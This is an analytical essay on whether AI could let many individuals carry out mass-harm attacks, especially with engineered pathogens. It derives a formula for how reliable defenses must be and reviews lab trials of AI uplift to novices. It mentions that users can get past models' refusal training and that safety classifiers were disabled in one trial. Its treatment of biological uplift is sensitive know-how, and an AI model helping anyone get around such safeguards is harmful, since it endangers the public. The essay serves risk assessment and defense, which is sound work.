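# How Many People Could Attack, and How Reliable Defenses Must Be, Once Dangerous AI Capabilities Spread

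## The argument about rare malice and widespread capability

States and large organizations have carried out nearly all the attacks that killed thousands of people or disabled systems that whole countries rely on. Since at least 2000, writers have argued that technology may change this. If millions of individuals gain the means of mass harm, even a tiny malicious share of them could carry out many attacks, and defenses would have to stop almost every one. Writers first made this argument about genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Since 2023, AI developers have made it about their own products, because a capable AI model might guide an untrained person through work that used to take an expert.

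The reasoning has four steps:

1. Causing mass harm takes both a motive and the ability.
2. Until now, few people have had the ability.
3. AI, together with other technology, may give the ability to very many people.
4. Among very many people, somebody will have the motive.

An example with invented numbers shows why the third step matters so much. Suppose one capable person in a million starts a serious attempt each year. With 1,000 capable people, that is one attempt every thousand years. With 10 million, it is ten a year, even though people are no more malicious. If every attempt would succeed without defenses, defenses that stop nine in ten would let through about one a year.

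### Joy's "extreme individuals"

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired* magazine in the spring of 2000. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. His reason, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), was that they need no massive research facilities. A nuclear weapon requires rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected the newer technologies to require neither, and he foresaw "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", a phrase that Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* reprinted in announcing one of his lectures.

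*Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid's (2001) reply to Joy, points out that he feared machines and organisms copying themselves out of control more than he feared their falling into the wrong hands. Brown and Duguid also doubted that the worry was as new as Joy supposed. In 1940 the Caltech physicist R. M. Langer promised every household its own uranium power supply, and even he expected trouble if the uranium reached "eccentrics and criminals".

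Brown and Duguid's main objection rested on the fact that the household power supply never came. Forecasters, they argued, assume that nothing will go wrong between the first example of a technology and the millionth. In 1974 nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but engineering trouble, public protest and regulation got in the way, and the country ended up with about 100. This is a good objection to assuming that everybody will soon own what a laboratory has produced. It works less well for software, which only has to be copied and doesn't need the customers, site and license that a reactor does. One of the examples in their own essay is the "I love you" computer virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila to machines around the world.

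### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

In 2019 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the malicious individuals Joy had mentioned, and roughly estimated how many there are, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He began with a thought experiment he called "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the thought experiment, physics has turned out differently, and anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

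In the story, Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, makes this discovery and tries to keep it secret. He fails because he has to tell colleagues about it to persuade them to stop publishing, and because any inventive science student could eventually work it out unaided. Governments might close physics departments or confiscate batteries. In the version Bostrom labels optimistic, many cities still burn, and the survivors live under close surveillance without electricity or glass.

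The people who burn the cities belong to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, actors who would behave in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Their motives include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, and curiosity about what would happen. He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to do such a thing, so a large enough population will contain people who do. He adds that after the first attack everybody would know the option existed.

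Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He offers no count of cases in support. The figure is a share of the population, so it must be converted to a yearly rate before it can be used in an estimate. If one person in a million would carry out such an attack once in a fifty-year adult life, the yearly rate is one attack per fifty million people. The estimate should also include only people who have the ability to attack, which may or may not go together with the motive.

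A rate that small is no great cause for alarm when few actors hold the capability, as Bostrom notes of a world where a handful of states have nuclear weapons and only one in a million actors able to launch a first strike would choose to. He sees danger when a technology becomes both destructive enough and easy enough to make. He imagines a "moderately easy" bomb, which takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and yields a few kilotons, and thinks most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent that could kill billions from a single release, he expects civilization would be devastated within a few years. He defines this devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

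He also estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from easy-to-use destructive technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilization, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. If the residual contains R people, and the probability is spread evenly over powers of ten from one up to some figure larger than R, the chance that R people are enough is proportional to log R. Halving R then lowers that chance by the fraction log 2 / log R. With R at 8,000, that is 0.30 / 3.90, or about 8 percent.

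That result averages over technologies nobody has invented yet. For one known kind of attack that people rarely attempt, halving the number who would try roughly halves the risk, so the size of the residual still matters a good deal. In a reply to the paper, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed shrinking the residual through deradicalization.

### A motive that "only has to materialize once"

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on January 26, 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). The essay quotes Joy at length and takes a section title from him.

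Amodei gives the example of a plague. The person who could release one today is probably a molecular biologist with a doctorate, a disciplined character and a career to lose. A disturbed loner might want to release one but lacks the skill to do much more than commit a school shooting. Amodei fears that "a genius in everyone's pocket" would give the loner the biologist's ability. He worries much less about a model providing a single dangerous fact than about it patiently helping an unskilled person through a long process over weeks or months, as technical support might. Researchers call the resulting increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task *uplift*. By the measurements of Amodei's company in mid-2025, AI models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

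He writes that even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the danger builds up over millions of people and several years.

But a motive that arises once leads to at most one attempt, which may fail. "Sooner or later" could also mean two years or two hundred, depending on how many people have the ability and how rare the motive is, and the essay doesn't quantify either.

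Amodei himself raises what he considers the best objection, that people may have the means to attack and still not use them. An epidemic could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at chosen victims. It also does not fit the military fantasies of many violent men, and most disturbed people would lack the patience for months of careful work. He calls this flimsy protection, since motives change and organized terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. In a footnote, he observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shooters later, and that he knows of no technological change behind the shift. If imitation governs the choice of method, the current lack of interest in biological attacks is poor evidence about the 2030s, but availability alone may not create that interest.

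Evidence from 2026 supports the argument better for computers than for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In a story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, the company said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, all five biological case studies involved researchers whose work also had possible peaceful uses. None of them is the untrained loner of the argument, but five cases noticed by one company cannot show that such loners are absent.

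*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) still listed bioterrorism among the risks of AI in September. Two months later, Amodei wrote that whether anyone can misuse a model depends on its developers' safeguards, and that no safeguards can reduce the risk to exactly zero (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

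### How a capability spreads

Diffusion, the spread of a capability from a few holders to many, usually takes time. Bostrom supposes that a dangerous technique might at first require special equipment and training, so that only people in one type of laboratory could use it, and that several years might pass before an average person could. During those years, employers can meaningfully reduce the risk by screening job applicants carefully, but screening hardly matters once the average person can use the technique.

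AI can shorten that interval in more than one way. Running a model gets cheaper as developers learn to get the same performance from smaller systems, so help that only a well-funded team could once afford becomes an ordinary purchase. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. A developer can't do any of this with copies of published weights, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately.

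Laboratory tools develop separately from AI. Amodei writes that advances in molecular biology have already lowered the barrier to biological weapons, especially by making materials easier to get, but that the work still takes an enormous amount of expertise. AI might supply much of that expertise, and simpler instruments might supply some of the manual skill. But a would-be attacker has to overcome every barrier, so the highest remaining one limits how many people are capable. The number of chatbot users is therefore a poor estimate of how many people could carry out an attack.

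### What counts as a defense

A defense here means any measure that could stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed. The most familiar is interdiction, in which police, intelligence services and informants discover a plot and break it up. Sellers can also screen purchases. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer has asked for, though Amodei noted in January 2026 that no American federal rule required them to.

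Other safeguards are built into AI products. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Amodei concedes that users can get past any model's training, so Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous output. For some models, these account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running the system, and he worries that competitors will leave them out to save money. Anthropic also lists offline monitoring, access controls and protection of the model weights against theft in a risk report.

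The main defense against attacks on computers is patching, the repair of software flaws before an attacker can use them. Governments can protect the public against disease with early detection, cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines. Amodei expects these measures to give only limited help for now, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a response has to be organized. Such protection can make an attack fail outright or reduce the number of deaths from one that succeeds, and an estimate has to treat these effects separately.

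An attacker's own mistakes may prevent harm, but they do not count as a defense. The threat of punishment does not count as one against the apocalyptic residual either. Bostrom argues that deterrence would not be enough against such people even if the police were certain to catch every one. Punishment can still reduce the number of other people who try.

### From the argument to an estimate

All four steps leave room for doubt. Far fewer people may be capable of an attack than use AI, and fewer than one in a million may have the motive. Attackers may also be incompetent. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin nerve gas in 1995, but its attempts to produce anthrax and Ebola failed, Amodei notes, even though Seiichi Endo, who worked on them, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Finally, some attacks may do less harm than feared because people can contain them.

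An estimate has to take these doubts one at a time, beginning with the standard that defenses must meet. Somebody chooses how much risk of a successful attack is tolerable over a period, say ten years, and a formula turns that choice into the *required reliability*, the lowest share of otherwise successful attempts that defenses may stop. The inputs to the formula come next:

- **N**, the number of capable actors, meaning people or small groups who could carry out a given attack if they chose to and nobody stopped them.
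- **q**, the rate of intent, the share of those actors who start a serious attempt in a given year.
- **s**, the unopposed success rate, the chance that an attempt would succeed if no defense acted against it. Evidence about attackers who give up or blunder belongs here or in q, and must not enter both.
- **k**, the number of separate attempts that one attacker makes in a year, which AI may raise.

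Multiplying these together gives the number of successful attacks to expect each year without any defense. Defense reliability, **r**, is the chance that all defenses together stop an attempt that would otherwise succeed. Records of plots that police have broken up help estimate one part of r, and tests of safeguards against attackers who change their methods help estimate another. Several imperfect defenses are less likely to add up to a reliable one if they fail for the same reasons. We need a value for r before we can usefully ask how much harm the remaining attacks would do and which strategies the estimates support.

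## Calculating the reliability that defenses need

The number of successful attacks to expect in a year is a single product:

N × q × k × s × (1 − r)

The first four factors give the successes to expect without defenses, and 1 − r is the share of them that defenses miss.

Arrest figures can be a misleading guide to r. If a police force arrests nine incompetent plotters and misses a tenth who is competent, its r is zero even though it arrested 90 percent of the plotters.

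An average is not yet a probability, and a safety limit is usually a probability. Write m for the number of successes to expect over the whole period, which is the product above multiplied by the number of years, T. Now cut the period into a very large number of slices, n. A success falls in any one slice with chance m/n, so every slice stays empty with chance (1 − m/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−m), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −m. The chance of at least one success in T years is therefore

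1 − exp(−N × q × k × s × (1 − r) × T)

If defenses let through an average of one attack per decade, there is still a 37 percent chance of a decade without any. If they let through an average of one a year, as in the earlier invented example with 10 million capable people, the chance of a decade without any is about one in 22,000.

Suppose a government will accept at most a chance ε of any successful attack over the period. Setting the expression above equal to ε and solving for r gives the required reliability:

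r = 1 − [−ln(1 − ε)] / (N × q × k × s × T)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp. When the tolerated risk ε is small, −ln(1 − ε) is almost the same as ε (for 1 percent it is 0.01005). So the share of otherwise successful attempts that defenses may miss is roughly ε divided by the number of successes expected without defenses.

### A worked example

Suppose one million actors are capable of an attack, and each year one in a million of them makes a single serious attempt. Without defenses, one attempt in five would succeed. The government wants no more than a 1 percent chance of a successful attack in ten years.

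Ten attempts will occur over the decade, and two of them would succeed without defenses. For a 99 percent chance that no attack succeeds, the expected number of successes must be at most 0.01005. Dividing that by 2 gives about 0.005, so defenses may miss one in 200 and must stop 99.5 percent. Calculating directly gives the same answer, because a 99 percent chance of stopping both attempts requires stopping each with a probability of √0.99, or about 0.995.

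| Capable actors (N) | Attempts per attacker (k) | Successes in ten years without defenses | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 95% |
| 1 million | 1 | 2 | 99.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 20 | 99.95% |
| 10 million | 10 | 200 | 99.995% |

Engineers often describe figures like these by counting nines. *Nines of Reliability*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the number of nines as −log10(1 − p), where p is the reliability. Raising reliability from 98 to 99 percent adds 0.3 of a nine because it halves the failure rate, while raising it from 62 to 63 percent adds only 0.012 because failures fall from 38 in a hundred to 37.

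On this scale, the four rows of the table require 1.3, 2.3, 3.3 and 4.3 nines. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold rise in N, q, k, s or T adds one nine to the requirement. According to the textbook, when a single failure means ruin, one more nine makes the expected lifespan ten times longer. With a million capable actors, defenses that stop 99.5 percent would hold for an average of about 1,000 years before the first successful attack, and defenses that stop 99.95 percent for about 10,000.

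The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Using Bostrom's estimate of one in a million in the example, converted to a yearly rate of one in 50 million, lowers the required reliability from 99.5 percent to 75 percent. If the other inputs stay as they were, accepting a 10 percent risk over the decade instead of 1 percent lowers it from 99.5 percent to 94.7 percent, or by about one nine.

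Defenses may be unnecessary when few people are capable of an attack. With the other inputs as in the example, the formula gives a negative r below about 5,000 capable actors, so the risk stays under the limit without defenses. The formula also gives the number of capable actors that defenses of a known reliability can handle: about 50,000 at 90 percent, 500,000 at 99 percent and 5 million at 99.9 percent.

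These inputs only illustrate the arithmetic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report by Luca Righetti, works through a real case.

### Sotos's model of how long a civilization lasts

Two papers applied similar reasoning to the Fermi paradox, the question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in so large and old a galaxy. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, argued that every species that reaches the space age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. Cooper also discussed how humanity might protect itself in the short term.

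In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2019) turned the idea into a model with two parameters. E is the number of people or groups able to end their civilization. It was small in the past, but biotechnology may raise it to thousands or millions. P, which depends on psychology and society, is the chance that any one of these people or groups does so in a given year.

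The steps are short. One entity refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. All E of them refrain with probability (1 − P)^E, and they go on refraining for y years with probability

(1 − P)^(E × y)

The median survival time is the value of y at which the probability of survival falls to one half, which is ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is very close to −P, so the median is about 0.7 / (E × P). The mean survival time is somewhat longer, at 1 / (−E × ln(1 − P)). Because −ln(1 − P) is larger than P, the mean is always less than 1 / (E × P). This upper limit is the paper's central result.

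Sotos estimated E, the number of people with the relevant skills, from papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, which gave about 180,000 authors. The medians for that value of E are as follows.

| Chance per person per year (P) | Median survival |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.6 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.9 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 385 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,850 years |

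The paper predicts a median of decades to centuries even with optimistic values for the psychological parameter (the rows for one in 10 million and one in 100 million).

Publishing a paper is weak evidence that somebody could end civilization, and other ways of counting capable people give very different totals. But the larger weakness is that P combines factors that the formula for required reliability separates, since P equals q × k × s × (1 − r). Suppose one author in a million makes an attempt each year and, without defenses, one attempt in five would succeed. The median survival time is then 19 years, and defenses that stop 98 percent of otherwise successful attempts raise it to about 1,000 years.

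One in five is a very high success rate for ending a civilization, since an attack could kill a great many people and still fall far short of that. If only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, the median is 3,850 years with no defenses. Moving from one value of s to the other changes the median by a factor of 200, but a reader of the model cannot see which value was chosen because s is included in P.

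### Testing the assumptions

Both formulas treat capable actors as interchangeable, but real actors differ. If each actor's chance of attacking is known, then for a given average chance, these differences always lower the chance of a year without an attack. If two people each have a 50 percent chance of attacking, the chance of no attack is 25 percent. If one is certain to attack and the other certain not to, the average is still 50 percent, but the chance of no attack is zero.

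This effect almost vanishes when the probabilities are small. If 180,000 people each have a one in 10 million chance of attacking in a year, the chance of at least one attack is 1.784 percent. If the same total risk is spread over 18 people with a one in a thousand chance each, the chance is 1.785 percent. The effect matters only when someone's chance is close to 1, and police are better suited than statistics to dealing with such a person.

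Whether skill and malice go together matters more. The s in the formula has to be the success rate of people who try, which may differ from the average among everyone capable. Suppose that a tenth of the million capable actors are experts who would succeed 65 percent of the time, while the rest would succeed 15 percent of the time. The average is still one in five. If all the attackers were experts, the required reliability would rise to 99.85 percent, and if none were, it would fall to 99.3 percent. Amodei's example of a disciplined biologist with a career to lose suggests the lower figure, but skill and malice can coincide, as they did in Seiichi Endo, the trained virologist in Aum Shinrikyo.

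Uncertainty about a rate that everybody shares raises the expected chance of survival, whereas known differences between people's rates lower it. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates the effect of uncertainty with a coin that God flips before creating the universe. If it lands heads, he makes 10 billion alien civilizations, and if it lands tails, he makes none. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because the coin may have landed tails.

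The same thing happens with the rate of intent, q. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that q is 0.1 in a million and a 10 percent chance that it is 9.1 in a million, so the mean is still one in a million. In the worked example without defenses, the chance of a decade with no successful attack is 14 percent if q is fixed at one in a million, but 74 percent with the uncertain q, because the true rate is probably low.

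This improves the odds of survival but hardly changes how reliable defenses must be. With q uncertain, limiting the risk over the decade to 1 percent requires 99.48 percent reliability instead of 99.50 percent. When defenses keep the risk low, the chance of an attack is nearly proportional to the attack rate, so it depends almost entirely on the mean of the possible rates. A planner who used the most likely value of q, 0.1 in a million, would conclude that 95 percent reliability was enough. The actual risk over the decade would then be 6.9 percent, nearly seven times the limit, and most of it would come from the one case in ten in which malice was much more common than the planner assumed.

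Uncertainty is a bigger problem when the model is applied to astronomy. Since the number of surviving civilizations halves with each median lifetime, Sotos calculates that only one in 10^24 would remain after 80 of them. He considers this compatible with the economist Robin Hanson's "Great Filter", the idea that something stops almost all life before it spreads between the stars. But the calculation assumes that every civilization faces roughly the same danger. If one civilization in a hundred had a P of practically zero, because its people were more peaceful or its biology harder to tamper with, then one in a hundred would survive however many lifetimes passed.

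That is too many. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) points out that all such explanations face this problem, because a cause that destroyed only 99 percent of civilizations would do little to explain the silence. The paper argues that, once the scientific uncertainties are properly treated, it is not at all unlikely, even before anybody looks, that humans are alone in the galaxy. If so, the silence can be explained without anything destroying civilizations, and the paper concludes that it gives no grounds for pessimism about humanity's survival. The empty sky is therefore poor support for Cooper and Sotos. The danger on Earth, however, depends on E and P here, whatever happened elsewhere.

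The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and that conditions stay the same. Attempts may cluster because attackers imitate each other or because AI helps many of them at once. For the same average number of attempts, clustering makes a decade with no successful attack more likely and makes the bad decades worse.

Defenders also learn from near misses and close the gaps they expose, while attackers who read about a failure avoid repeating it. So r changes from year to year, and the calculation has to add up the expected successes for each year. In the worked example, the limit is about 0.01 expected successes over the whole decade. If defenses worked perfectly for nine years and stopped only 90 percent in the tenth, they would let through 0.02 in that year alone, twice the limit.

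N also changes. If it grew steadily from 100,000 to one million during the decade, defenses would have to stop an average of 98.8 percent of attacks, compared with 99.5 percent if N were one million throughout. But the next decade would begin with N at one million.

### What a record of no attacks can show

Most of the attacks in question have never happened, which makes their rate hard to estimate. Statisticians can still put an upper bound on the probability of such events with the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, and n is large, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. The rule follows from the chance of seeing no events, which is (1 − p)^n if the event has probability p in each trial. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n for large n, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996.

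*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, who may wrongly conclude that an operation with no reported complications has no risk. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 trials. At 30 trials the exact upper bound is 9.5 percent and the rule gives 10 percent, while at 10 trials the figures are 26 and 30 percent.

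The rule gives little reassurance about attacks. Suppose that 180,000 people had been able to carry out a certain attack for 20 years and nobody had done so. That is 3.6 million person-years, so the upper bound on the yearly chance per person is 3 divided by 3.6 million, or about one in 1.2 million. Even with a chance that small, the upper bound for all 180,000 people together is 0.15 attacks a year. This equals 3 divided by the 20 years, because the number of people cancels out.

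At that upper bound, the chance of an attack in the next ten years is 78 percent. So twenty years without an attack are consistent with a large risk, even if nothing changes. If the number of capable people then grew tenfold and the upper bound per person stayed the same, the total upper bound would rise to 1.5 attacks a year.

The twenty quiet years also count as evidence about motive only if the 180,000 people really had the ability to attack. If only a tenth of them did, the bound on each person's chance of attacking is ten times higher, at one in 120,000. And if the record shows only that no attack succeeded, and not that none was attempted, it puts a bound only on the product q × k × s × (1 − r). In that case, we can't tell whether few people attacked or many tried and failed.

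Testers can apply the rule to defenses by counting the simulated attacks that get through. To show with 95 percent confidence that a defense stops at least 99.5 percent of attempts that would otherwise succeed, they need about 600 realistic tests with no attack getting through. For 99.95 percent they need about 6,000, and for 99.995 percent about 60,000. If one attack gets through, the 99.5 percent target requires about 950 tests instead of 600.

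Real attacks are too rare to provide that many trials. In the worked example, an attempt that would succeed without defenses occurs once every five years, so observing 600 of them would take 3,000 years. Defenders therefore have to get their evidence from exercises, in which the test attackers may be less inventive than real ones.

An upper bound is also a bad substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95 percent bounds out of caution may backfire when the numbers go into further calculations. One reason, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that multiplying several bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the 5 percent level of each bound.

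The required-reliability formula multiplies several estimates, so using an upper bound for each one exaggerates the result. Suppose that n person-years without an attempt give a 95 percent upper bound of 3/n on the rate of attempts, and t clean tests give a 95 percent upper bound of 3/t on the share that defenses miss. The product of these bounds is 9/(n × t). If every value of each rate was equally likely beforehand, the correct 95 percent bound on the product is only about 4/(n × t), and the chance that the true figure exceeds 9/(n × t) is below 1 percent. The exaggeration is worse with three or four bounds, and a policy maker could not validly compare the result with a properly calculated risk.

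Statisticians can represent ignorance in different ways, and the choice affects the estimate. After twenty years without an attack, a statistician who began by treating every yearly probability as equally likely would put the chance of an attack in the next year at 4.5 percent. Another who began with the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1, would put it at 2.4 percent from the same record.

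*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means using everything known about the event to form a prior, then reporting the whole range of possible values with their probabilities. For N, q, k, s and r, an analyst can draw each input at random from its plausible range, multiply, and repeat many thousands of times, much as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did for alien civilizations. This produces a range of risks, and their average is the number to compare with the limit ε.

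## Counting the people who could carry out an attack

Analysts estimate N, the number of people who could carry out a mass-harm attack, by taking a group they can count, such as people with biology doctorates, and multiplying its size by the share who could get through each difficult stage of the work. The estimate depends on the type of attack, because far more people could carry out one that kills a dozen people than one that kills a million. It also depends on the time, money and tools the analyst assumes an attacker has.

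### Esvelt's 5,000

The MIT biotechnologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, made an estimate of this kind for a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in December 2021. He wanted to know how many people could make most known viruses by following published instructions. According to OECD records, more than two million people had earned doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over the previous thirty years. He assumed that one in twenty had any training in growing mammalian cells, and that one in twenty of those was skilled and practiced enough to succeed:

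2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

Only the figure of two million comes from data. Esvelt cites nothing for the two fractions and presents them as cautious guesses, since many biomedical researchers learn to grow cells. If each fraction were one in ten, the count would be 20,000, and if each were one in forty, it would be 1,250. The two million may also overstate how many people have current skills, because somebody who graduated in 1992 may not have done an experiment for twenty years. However, Esvelt thought that research technicians and students with the same skills might be about as numerous as the doctorate holders, which would bring the total to about 10,000. He supposed that many of these people already had a laboratory to work in and that others could afford one on an upper-middle-class salary.

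These guesses strongly affect how reliable defenses must be. In the previous section's worked example, the risk stays under the limit of 1 percent per decade without defenses if N is below about 5,000. With 10,000 capable people, defenses have to stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and with 20,000, three quarters. A government would presumably want a much lower limit for an attack that caused a pandemic.

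In 2021, Esvelt put the number of people who could start a pandemic at zero, as far as anybody knew, rather than 5,000, because an attacker would also have to know of a virus that would cause one. Scientists had spent well over $100 million looking for such viruses without finding a truly credible threat. He feared that a successful search would raise the number from zero to thousands, and he asked Congress to stop funding the search. So N can stay at zero for years and then jump when somebody publishes a result.

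Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, forecast eleven months later that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they needed to cause new pandemics single-handedly. New graduates alone would not raise the count that far. Two million doctorates in thirty years is about 67,000 a year, and if one recipient in 400 is capable, that adds only about 1,700 people in a decade, even if nobody retires. To reach 20,000, the capable share of doctorate holders would have to triple, or the count would have to include many people without a doctorate. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the work getting easier and the information spreading. It appeared two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It covers only people who are already skilled, so novices who reach the same standard with AI would add to the total.

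| Group | N | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of biomedical papers | about 180,000 | Sotos |
| Doctorates able to make a known virus, 2021 | over 5,000 | Esvelt |
| The same, plus technicians and students | perhaps 10,000 | Esvelt |
| Actors with a credible pandemic agent, 2021 | 0 | Esvelt |
| Skilled people with the information to cause a pandemic, by 2032 | tens of thousands | Esvelt |

### How AI brings in novices

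Once we include novices, we can estimate N by dividing the population into groups, multiplying the size of each group by the share who could carry out an attack, and adding the results. As an invented example, if 100 million people have some school biology and one in a million of them could do what Esvelt's 5,000 people with doctorates could, they add only 100 to N. If AI raises that share to one in 10,000, they add 10,000, twice as many as the people with doctorates. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers could not detect a share that small.

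Knowing that AI doubles or triples a novice's chances is therefore of little use without a measurement of those chances without AI. Analysts can also count the same obstacle twice. They can treat a novice with a 5 percent chance of completing the work as a twentieth of a capable actor, or as one whole actor with a low unopposed success rate, s. An analyst who applies the 5 percent in both places underestimates the risk by a factor of twenty.

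### What laboratory trials have measured

The largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe earlier hands-on studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten people or fewer. In their own trial, they randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

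Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants received no written procedures and no teaching apart from safety and AI training.

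Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Subject experts and practiced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they did not finish.

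Because so few participants finished, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial with these completion rates would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

One of the trial's senior authors, writing for the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), values the result partly because it established how well novices do, which had been a major point of disagreement. Nine of the 153 participants, or 6 percent, finished the core tasks. Esvelt had assumed that 0.25 percent of people with life-science doctorates could make a virus. Novices are unlikely to be more capable than people with doctorates, so either Esvelt's fractions are much too low or the trial was much easier than actually making a virus.

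The trial was easier in several ways. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do each task separately, so nobody had to combine the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project on their own. The trial also covered only laboratory work, whereas an attacker would still have to use what they had made.

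In other ways it was harder, because participants could not study at home or ask anybody for help, and they had only eight weeks. Some made little use of AI, and 40 percent of those who had it never uploaded a picture to it. Most participants were undergraduates, half of them in biological subjects, so they do not represent either a disturbed loner or an organized group well.

The omitted steps could matter more to N than the measured uplift. Suppose one in a thousand people who finish the core tasks could also do everything the trial left out. Ten million novices like these would then add 600 to N. Uplift of 1.4 would raise that to about 850, and uplift of 2.62, the top of the estimated range, would raise it to about 1,570. If one in ten could do the rest, the same ten million would add 60,000 before any uplift.

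The trial also tested AI at only one point in time, and four new frontier models launched while it was running. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organization RAND. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with AI had asked for the right materials but only 12 had succeeded, which suggested that they lacked hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had tried a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

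The AI had often given incorrect advice to the participants who went wrong at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 participants who requested materials had had a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably an upper limit, because the people who went wrong at the planning stage may also have been worse at lab work.

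In 2025, AI already helped far more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Accuracy on written problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, but the models tested on each came from roughly the same months, so most of the advantage apparently did not carry over to physical work.

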